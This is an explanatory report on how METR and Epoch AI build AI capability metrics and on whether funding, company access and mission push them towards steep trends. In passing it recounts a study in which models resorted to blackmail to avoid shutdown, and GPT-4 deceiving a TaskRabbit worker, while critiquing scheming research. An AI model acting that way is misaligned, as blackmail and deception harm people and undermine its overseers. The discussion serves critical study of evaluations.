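# Incentives and conflicts of interest when the same group designs an AI metric and forecasts from it

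## How a group builds an AI metric and forecasts from it

An AI capability metric is a number that represents how much an AI system can do. The simplest is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers. More ambitious metrics put systems from many years on one scale, so that readers can see a trend and extend it. Two small research organisations, METR and Epoch AI, build the best-known of these scales, test new models on them, and publish forecasts from the results.

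Critics and defenders disagree about whether a group that designs an AI metric and forecasts from it has reasons to prefer a striking trend, and whether those reasons have affected its numbers. Such reasons can distort the numbers only where someone has a choice to make, so this section explains how the numbers are produced and which steps involve choices.

### The groups and the three roles

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. It wants to know whether their developers "are on track to lose control of them", and it publishes evidence on capabilities and risks to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes.

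Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI models and hardware, builds benchmarks, and does paid research for companies and governments. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that its mission is to improve society's understanding of the trajectory of AI, and that the organisation is neutral on whether advancing AI will benefit society.

The AI Futures Project is a smaller nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. Its first big project was AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and its staff now maintain a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model.

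Building an AI metric and forecasting from it involves three roles. The designer decides what to count and how, the measurer runs models through the tests and reports the scores, and the forecaster extends the trend to a future date. A different organisation could fill each role. With inflation, a statistics office designs and computes the index, while banks and traders do much of the forecasting.

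In AI these roles overlap. METR fills all three for its main metric, the time horizon. Epoch AI does the same for its capabilities index, and the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), includes simple forecasts of future capabilities. The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts, and it relies on METR's metric to do so. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time horizon paper, has written on METR's site that the AI Futures Model's date for a fully automated programmer can fall anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on one assumption about how time horizons will grow. Staff at the two groups also engage with each other's work. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and two of the AI Futures Project's current staff, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, commented on drafts of METR's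 time horizon paper.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete. They measured length by the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes, which is usually much shorter.

METR began by collecting 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, its collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research. METR wrote the other 66 for the paper and kept them to a few seconds each, because the earliest models fail at nearly everything longer. In one of these, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it has to make a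 program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

METR next timed people on the tasks to get human baselines, recording more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made most of the attempts at the longer tasks, while METR's own employees did the very short ones. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary mean does. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length instead.

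Then they ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set the pass mark at roughly human performance.

A curve turns these marks into a time horizon. Models nearly always succeed at very short tasks and nearly always fail at very long ones, so the success rate slides from near 100% to near 0% as tasks lengthen. The authors fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to that slide. In a rearranged form of their equation, the chance of success is

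p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted for each model. β sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Finally, the group plots every leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where each doubling takes the same space, and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240, based on 12 models released between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

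Suppose three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and a fourth gives up. METR's method excludes the fourth attempt and rates the task at 60 minutes, the geometric mean of the other three times. (The ordinary mean would be 70.) Now suppose a model succeeds on 80% of its runs at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. The curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 passes through all three points, so the model's 50% time horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

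Suppose too that the best model seven months earlier had a horizon of 30 minutes, and the best model seven months before that had 15. The doubling time is then seven months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and getting from one hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, those doublings take a little over four years.

That forecast is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the one-hour figure. If the one-hour figure was twice the true value, the forecast slips by one doubling, or seven months, whereas if the doubling time was really 14 months, it slips by more than four years. Anyone checking the forecast for distortion should therefore examine the doubling time most closely.

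If the trend continues and carries over to real software work, Kwa and colleagues expect AI to be able to do month-long software tasks at 50% reliability around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, they put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. They add that the interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from possible changes in the trend and from differences between test tasks and real ones. METR's public announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), extrapolated in its opening summary that in under five years agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

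METR has rebuilt the metric as models have become too capable for it to measure well. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, which METR (2026) acknowledged was a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". By May it was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relayed the update's main figures from the news site The Information: recent models handle tasks of about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

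### Epoch AI's index and FrontierMath

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, merges scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. It uses the same S-shaped curve as METR, but METR bases a task's difficulty on the time people need to complete it, while Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores. Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness together. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the index's launch, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Because all these values are estimated together, new results can slightly shift the score of a model that nobody has retested.

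FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point or none. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and has the statements and solutions of all but 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the current version, which has 338 problems. Epoch AI created this version in June 2026 by correcting 135 problems and removing 12 others, together 42% of the earlier set.

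### Where discretion enters

A discretionary choice is one that competent people could reasonably make differently. The time horizon involves at least six such choices, and most have a counterpart in Epoch AI's work.

- Which tasks to use. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein gave three reasons for concentrating on software: the dangers METR worries about run through it, AI developers concentrate on it, and a computer can mark the answers. Other fields give other numbers. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. For the ECI, the matching choice is which benchmarks to admit.
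- Whom to time, and how to average. On a handful of real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR also had to decide what to do with failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human times and found that counting failures moved the horizons by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried.
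- What success rate to require. Horizons at 80% are four to six times shorter than at 50%, though the doubling time is almost the same (204 days against 207).
- Which curves to fit, and to which years. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one. They found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. For the trend line, fitting only 2024 and 2025 moved METR's original date for month-long tasks by about two and a half years.
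- Which number to put first. METR's 2025 announcement led with a doubling time of seven months. Further down it gave a looser range of one to four doublings a year. Headline figures also shed their error bars as they travel: METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Sometimes they change altogether. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the original plot's doubling time as four months.
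- What to publish, and when. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its policy is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. It lacks the capacity to test everything, skips some releases, and tends to put first the evaluations that feed into assessments of AI risk.

### Interest, bias and error

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest could sway a judgement that ought to serve another purpose. It depends on a person's position, so a judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has a conflict from the start, even if the ruling is correct.

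The interest can also be non-financial, meaning any other stake in the outcome, such as a mission, a belief already defended in public, a reputation, or loyalty to former colleagues. An organisation that exists to warn of a danger has such an interest, and so does a commentator who has spent years predicting that AI progress would stall. METR's short public statement on conflicts of interest concerns its assessments of companies, which it wants to be accurate and impartial. Bias in the overall trend is a somewhat different concern, because a group could treat OpenAI and Google equally fairly and still skew the trend.

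Bias is a tendency of results to fall on one side of the truth. It can exist without anyone being dishonest or having an interest in the result. Kwa and colleagues, for example, dropped failed human attempts, partly because using them properly would have taken many more attempts. They point out that dropping them probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what the models can do, which works against anyone who wants a dramatic chart.

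An honest error is a mistake that could as easily have gone the other way. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in a curve-fitting setting that had affected its measurements. The faulty FrontierMath problems may be errors of the same sort. A single mistake rarely shows whether researchers' interests played a part, because those interests can affect which mistakes get corrected. Suppose one coding error turns a true doubling time of seven months into five, and another turns it into nine. If the researchers expected a fast trend, they may recheck the nine and publish the five, which biases the published record even though both errors were honest.

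## Who funds and staffs the measuring groups

METR and Epoch AI both name their main funders. Epoch AI gives a date and an amount for nearly every donation of $70,000 or more, while METR mostly leaves out the amounts. METR takes no money from AI companies but relies on them for access to models. Epoch AI works for AI companies, owns shares in the industry, and gets almost all of its donations from one funder.

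None of this is evidence of bias on its own. Each interest matters according to which way it would skew a trend line, and some would skew it in opposite directions.

### METR's donors

METR started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. It became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its first large funding came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a scheme run from TED, the nonprofit behind the TED talks, to gather money from big philanthropists. About $38 million went to Canary, a joint effort between METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and METR's share was about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The Audacious Project's funders include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and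 the Skoll Foundation, but METR did not specify which of them paid for Canary.

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious money. These donors are paying for more than the time horizon. METR plans to study autonomous capabilities, track whether AI is speeding up its own development, test how well companies monitor their AI agents, and investigate incidents.

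METR's named funders also include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Some money comes from pooled funds, whose managers decide where to send donations from many people. Some comes on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making programme. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for the most capable models. METR advises the office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

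Donors to METR are mostly paying for early warning of a catastrophe. That warning seems more valuable when AI is improving quickly, so relying on donations gives METR an incentive to report a steeper trend. METR's *Why donate?* lists the time horizon first among three examples of what donations have produced, cites the seven-month doubling time, and says the research is now central to forecasts of AI's effects. But the third example is a trial in which METR found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them, which suggests that METR does not appeal to donors through alarm alone.

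METR has become stricter about gifts from people who work at AI companies. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was open to donations from individual employees if, among other conditions, they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. It now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". A lot of money is at stake, since Anthropic alone was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

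An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company would have a reason to want METR to judge Anthropic leniently. The employee might also want METR's measurements to show fast AI progress generally, since the shares gain value when investors expect it. The new rule stops such an employee from funding METR directly. However, METR's wording may still allow the employee to give to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR without the employee's direction.

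### METR's access to models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR model access and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for use of their models. METR describes the free tokens as "significant" but does not say how much they are worth. It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Running every new model several times on long tasks is expensive, so if the companies withdrew the tokens, METR would have to raise more money or test less.

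METR also needs access to unreleased models and information about how companies use them, which donors cannot provide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of whether AI agents inside four companies could start operating without permission, describes how this need limited the work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each drop out silently before approving the use of their private information. METR set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR attributed the exit option and the high bar to its need for good working relationships. It still stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report.

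Anthropic could veto the publication of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which METR wrote under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. In the review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block publication.

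A group that depends on a company for access has an incentive to report gentler findings about that company's safety. The effect on the capability trend is harder to predict, but dependence may well encourage the group to report higher capabilities, because a company usually likes to see the model it sells score highly. A group that gave in to both pressures would publish a steep capability trend alongside mild assessments of the companies' safety.

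METR summarises its conflict of interest policy as a commitment to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. The summary does not mention METR's time horizon metric.

### Epoch AI's main donor

Most of Epoch AI's donations come from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that used the name Open Philanthropy until 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, it has made nine grants:

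| Date | Amount | Earmarked for |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | – |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | – |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | – |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | – |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | – |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing costs |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | – |

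These add up to $47,845,707. The other donations with stated amounts come to $2,211,000: $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $600,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and $965,000 from five smaller donors. Coefficient Giving's share is therefore

47,845,707 / (47,845,707 + 2,211,000) = 95.6%.

The October 2026 grant is nearly as large as the previous eight combined, but the dependence predates it. The share was already about 93% before that month.

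The sum leaves out donations under $70,000, clients' fees and gains on investments. It also leaves out Schmidt Sciences' payment in December 2025 for a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, because Epoch AI gives no amount for it. The missing donations are unlikely to change Coefficient Giving's share much, since even an extra $5 million from other donors would only lower it to 87%. Fees could matter more, but Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations, so Coefficient Giving probably supplies at least half of its whole income.

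Any organisation this dependent on one donor has a reason to avoid disappointing it, but it is less obvious which findings would disappoint Coefficient Giving. It spends heavily on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and evidence of rapid progress makes that spending look wise, which gives it a reason to prefer a steeper trend. But a funder that plans around Epoch AI's data also has a reason to want accurate data. If it believed that dangerous systems were three years away when they were really ten, it would rush money into projects that could have waited.

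### Epoch AI's clients and shares

Epoch AI also does work for outside organisations, including four frontier AI companies. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and in 2026 it hired Epoch AI again to audit the benchmark's data and provide a program to check answers to FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. It also tested an AI mathematics assistant on FrontierMath for Google DeepMind in 2026 and ran a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Epoch AI does not publish its fees, and it may leave engagements under $30,000 off its list.

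Epoch AI says in *Work with our experts* that it worked with Google DeepMind on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company whose models appear in the index therefore took part in the research that defined it.

Each AI company would like its own models to rank first. Having several rivals as clients gives Epoch AI some protection against favouring one of them, since a benchmark that overrated OpenAI's models would annoy Google DeepMind. It gives much less protection against overstating the trend, because none of the companies would have much reason to complain if a benchmark made everyone's latest models look more impressive than they are. If these clients have any effect on the trend's slope, it is to make it steeper.

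Epoch AI also works for investors. It has consulted for AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, and in 2025 it researched trends in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for Sequoia Capital Global Equities. It also offers a retainer service, which includes answers to clients' questions within 24 hours and forecasts of the AI market. An investor who trades on a forecast can lose money whether it is too high or too low, so this work gives Epoch AI an incentive to be accurate. It also creates a weaker incentive to report striking results, because fewer firms would pay for rapid advice if AI stopped changing.

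Governments and other nonprofits make up much of the remaining list. Epoch AI has advised the European AI Office and Britain's science and technology department, and it worked with METR in 2025 on a software engineering benchmark. Both groups have the European AI Office as a client and Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors. Because of these ties, agreement between their trends is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

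Before accepting a partner, Epoch AI asks whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether the work will deepen its own understanding, and whether it can publish the results with full editorial independence. It makes exceptions to publication for work such as sensitive advice to governments. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, and it spends the profits mainly on its public research. Editorial independence protects what Epoch AI can write about a finished project, but clients' money still affects which questions get staff time.

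Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains would give it more money "in scenarios when our work matters most". The stocks serve as a hedge because they should rise if AI advances quickly, when the world most needs good information about it. Epoch AI would lose money if AI stalls, but its work would then be less urgent.

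AI shares rise in value when people expect rapid progress, so owning them gives a measuring group an incentive to show a steeper trend, though probably a weak one. If Epoch AI held $5 million of these shares (it does not disclose the amount) and one dramatic chart raised their price by 0.1%, it would gain $5,000. The October 2026 grant was more than 4,500 times that amount, so anyone looking for a financial motive at Epoch AI has more reason to examine the donor than the portfolio.

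### The funders' own stakes in AI companies

Some of the people behind these grants have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Other investors in that round included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Any shares they kept from that round would have multiplied in value.

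Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disclosed while working there that his wife was the president and a co-founder of Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI. She had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. Karnofsky often opened meetings by disclosing the conflict, and he said he might only advise on safety standards, with no formal powers. He no longer works for the funder.

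Coefficient Giving defines a conflict of interest broadly, as an "actual or perceived conflict" between someone's private interests and their official duties. It requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose certain close relationships. The definition applies to people acting for Coefficient Giving and does not address a donor's investments.

A donor with a stake in Anthropic could gain or lose from a steep trend. The shares would rise if investors took the trend as a promise of future profits, and fall if governments took it as a threat and restricted the company. For the donor's shares to influence a researcher's choice of curve, the donor would also have to care about the result, the grant-maker would have to notice, and the researcher would have to respond to what the grant-maker wanted. The donor's stake is therefore much weaker ground for suspicion than a researcher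 owning the shares would be.

### Where the staff come from, and where some went

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, argued online in 2026 about how many of its staff came from the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers and donors who worry about catastrophe from AI. The dispute began over whether METR was using up scarce talent. Barnes wrote that only two or three current employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. A critic disagreed, recognising about half the staff as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, and named 14 of them, whose backgrounds included research posts, fellowships and grant-making.

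Barnes replied that most of the 14 did not fit her description. Some had come straight from university, and others had done part-time or non-technical work. She also admitted that she had originally overstated her claim, and narrowed it to full-time technical roles. The critic had not meant to count only technical work, so both can be right.

The critic's broader count is more useful for judging bias, because people can absorb a community's beliefs on a fellowship or in a grant-making job as easily as in a laboratory. If many of METR's staff arrived already expecting powerful AI soon, they have a reason to favour a steeper trend, which would support their belief. But anyone who thinks advanced AI could kill a great many people also has good reason to be relieved by a flat trend.

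METR competes with AI companies for researchers and has told donors that the companies' rising salaries make hiring harder. A researcher who might later want to work at one of those companies has a reason to avoid antagonising them. This is another incentive for lenient findings about companies, but it has no clear effect on the trend.

Epoch AI's best-known staffing controversy began in 2025, when Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil resigned to found Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI models can learn to do people's jobs. The company aims to automate the whole economy. Some members of the AI safety community were angry that donations meant to make AI safer had supported people who now intended to speed up its development. Others answered that Epoch AI had never been a safety organisation and that donors had received the research they paid for.

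A company like Mechanize has an interest in convincing investors that AI will soon do long and difficult work. An employee of a measuring group who was planning to start such a company would have the same interest, and so a reason to favour a steeper trend. But Mechanize's founders did not talk as if they were trying to exaggerate the trend. When they left to start the company, they publicly expected AI to transform the economy over decades, which is slow by the standards of the AI safety community.

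Jaime Sevilla, who stayed on as Epoch AI's director, set out his views during the dispute. He had started the organisation partly to get better evidence on the risks of AI, and had grown more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. On balance he supported faster development, though he put the chance that AI turns out badly for humanity at 15%. He said his staff held a range of views. His median date for the full automation of society was 2045. That forecast gives him a reputational stake in a slower trend, since a sharp acceleration in the 2020s would make his date look too late.

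## The argument that mission and publicity favour striking trends

Critics who suspect that groups measuring AI exaggerate their results argue that attention, shared beliefs and reputation all favour a dramatic result, and that these pressures affect honest people too. They seldom accuse anyone of faking data. Most were writing about AI evaluations in general, meaning tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Only some had METR's graph in mind, so not all of their arguments apply to it.

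### Rewards for a dramatic result

Anton Leicht argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators get two rewards for alarming results. Leicht, who supports evaluations and considers them a cornerstone of AI safety policy, was writing when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model.

The first reward is attention, because news of a "new, crazy, scary thing" that a model can do is popular with the media, with founders and on social media. The second comes from the companies that build the models, which benefit from such findings because a model that can scheme or hack must also be powerful. OpenAI says it is on track to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what a skilled person can, and Leicht thinks evidence that its models can scheme and plan supports that claim. Companies can promote such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results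 to feature when they release a model.

Leicht thinks these rewards push evaluators towards measuring capabilities (what a model can do) and away from measuring propensities (what it is likely to do). A headline about a misbehaving model attracts almost as much attention if the model misbehaves 1% of the time as if it does so 50% of the time, so evaluators get little extra attention for measuring how often it happens.

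The incentive may be stronger for a trend line. A doubling time of four months is more striking than one of seven, and two months would be more striking still, so the reward for a more dramatic result doesn't level off as it does in Leicht's example. But Leicht did not discuss the time horizon or accuse evaluators of altering numbers, and put much of the blame on the media, politics and commerce.

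Some researchers openly defend seeking dramatic results. In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional person's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down, and some of the models resorted to blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the aim was to educate people by trying to "purposely create a demo which is as shockingly harmful as possible" (*Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*). The team kept removing the model's harmless options until the harmful one looked best.

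In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, reports that some safety researchers advocate "scary demos" because the demos bring funding into the field. Mayne expects them to raise more resources than they misdirect, but he still opposes overstating risks, partly because funders and the public may stop believing the field.

Lynch and Mayne give direct evidence of a motive, which is rare in this debate, but they were talking about staged demonstrations of bad behaviour, and neither was describing METR or Epoch AI.

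Funders may have simpler reasons to like evaluations. A contributor to the online discussion *What's the deal with evals* speculated that an evaluation gives a funder something concrete to point to, and that paying for evaluations keeps the funder on good terms with AI companies, because the companies like them. Those motives would explain why evaluators get money, but they would give funders no reason to prefer a steep trend to a flat one.

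Leicht also objected that many prominent evaluation groups share their funders with supposedly independent policy groups that campaign for evaluations to be required by law. In effect, those policy groups are campaigning for their sister organisations' income. This gives evaluators a reason to prefer a steep trend, since compulsory testing seems more urgent when AI is improving quickly. Leicht proposed that evaluators become ordinary companies with no mission, and that governments and other bodies with no stake in the industry decide when to hire them. Profit also creates conflicts. Dan Hendrycks helped to draft a Californian AI safety bill, SB-1047, while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Leicht says that Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but that the bill lost support because of it.

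Leicht predicted that opponents of regulation would use these funding links in their attacks. In September 2026 Kevin Bass (2026) did so in a post on X, alleging that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, that METR's funding depends on that stock, and that METR is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". The payroll claim is wrong because METR takes no money from AI companies. Some of the field's donors did invest early in Anthropic, but Bass did not show that this had changed any measurement.

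### Shared beliefs and weak controls

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes the most scholarly case that belief can distort this kind of research. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises studies of AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It compares these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

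A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers raised her like a child and recorded her most impressive feats without asking how often such combinations of signs would arise by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Terrace had hoped to prove that apes could use language, but the recordings showed the trainers unconsciously prompting the right signs. Funders withdrew from the whole field after he published.

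Summerfield and colleagues see similar conditions in research on scheming. They argue that the researchers' sincere worry about AI makes them prone to over-interpret signs of danger. Most of the papers are by a small, overlapping set of people who belong to a "tight-knit community" that has argued that AGI could arrive soon. Summerfield and colleagues found that many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, had unclear theories, and exaggerated their findings.

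One of their anecdotes is about work by the team that later became METR, when it was part of the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model, in an experiment the team ran, deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep bots out. People who repeated the story often omitted that the researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

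METR based the time horizon on repeated runs of every model on a large set of tasks, with human times for comparison, rather than on anecdotes. The complaint about unclear theory fits better, because nobody has a good account of why the time a person needs should determine how hard a task is for a machine. Summerfield and colleagues themselves cited METR's seven-month doubling time, without criticism, as a reason to expect AI agents to become more capable. Their institute also funds METR, so at least one of METR's funders employs people who publicly ask for more rigour and less drama.

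Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, objected to the criticism, saying his team had always presented the study as a stress test and was not to blame for others' misreadings. Ryan Greenblatt felt the critics had grouped his work with weaker studies, although Summerfield and colleagues had praised his control condition. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, took the critics' paper as proof that the evaluations were "effectively designed to grab headlines". Sacks also had an interest, because evidence of dangerous behaviour strengthens the case for regulation, which he has resisted.

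Summerfield and colleagues documented a shared belief and flawed methods, but that does not establish that the belief caused the flaws. According to Transformer, a broader review of 445 AI evaluations across many fields, by Mayne and researchers at the institute and Oxford, found that papers often failed to define their concepts, scored results poorly and claimed more than the evidence warranted. If evaluations with no connection to catastrophe have the same flaws, the habits of machine learning research may explain them just as well as a safety mission does.

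Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, joked in 2025 about why METR had put four predictions next to the actual result in the main chart of its trial of AI coding tools. He said that METR, like all AI safety institutes, "is run by devout rationalists", members of an online community devoted to clear reasoning and forecasting that overlaps heavily with the AI safety field. His serious objection was statistical: practice and tiredness could have distorted the comparison, because each of the 16 programmers did some tasks with AI and some without, in whatever order they liked.

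Recht joked about METR's worldview and found a flaw in its analysis of the trial, but he did not connect the two. Connecting them would be hard because the trial found that AI tools made programmers 19% slower, an awkward result for anyone who wants progress to look rapid. Recht also considered METR's analysis no better or worse than any other in quantitative social science.

There is better evidence that METR's leaders have beliefs at stake. In an interview recorded in February 2025, a month before METR published its graph, Beth Barnes said that, to the extent she was an expert, "I am an expert telling you you should freak out". A flat trend would have been embarrassing after that statement. But METR had probably collected much of its data by February, so the trend may have caused Barnes's alarm, rather than her alarm influencing the trend.

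### Free publicity for AI companies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* in early 2026 that "doomers", people who warn that AI could destroy humanity, had given AI companies "essentially free publicity" by insisting that AGI was close. In his view, this made the companies rich on promises they had not kept and helped persuade the American government that language models were vital to the nation. He thought this contributed to the government pressing Anthropic to let the military use its models in ways the company opposed.

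Marcus's charge of an own goal is that people helped the other side by accident, and he grants that most of those involved meant well. He directed the charge at the loudest doomers and did not mention METR.

If Marcus is right, the mission of preventing a catastrophe does not clearly favour a striking trend. A group that wanted to slow AI down and believed that dramatic charts speed it up would have a reason to make its charts less dramatic. The mission gives a group a reason to present a striking trend only if the group expects its audience to respond with caution.

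### How the graph became famous

METR's graph reached audiences that most research never does. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article by Kevin Roose reprinted in The Star, reports that researchers and Wall Street investors pored over each new data point and that AI companies tried to beat each other's scores. Roose thought it might be only a slight exaggeration to say that the graph was "holding up the global stock market". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used the graph to argue for stronger safeguards.

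Investors drew bolder conclusions from the graph than METR had. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia published *2026*, which called the performance of AI agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". Using METR's seven-month doubling time, Sequoia projected that by 2028 agents would reliably do tasks that take an expert a day, by 2034 tasks that take a year, and by 2037 tasks that take a century.

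Sequoia started from agents that could work reliably for about 30 minutes. A century of full-time work is about 200,000 hours, so its last projection requires

log₂(200,000 / 0.5) ≈ 18.6 doublings.

METR's original data ran from two seconds to 110 minutes, or fewer than 12 doublings. Sequoia therefore extended the trend over a much longer span than the data covered. Kwa and colleagues had stopped at month-long tasks and given a range, but Sequoia gave no range. Sequoia invests in AI companies and was urging founders to build on these agents, so it had a clear interest in the steep version of the trend.

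Exaggeration by readers is not evidence that METR exaggerated. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, remarked that a metric that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it loses in precision", and other people can cause that loss without the group that made the metric. But METR benefits from the popularity even if others did the exaggerating. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of the outside evaluators that AI companies should embed among their staff. An obscure group would probably not have got that endorsement.

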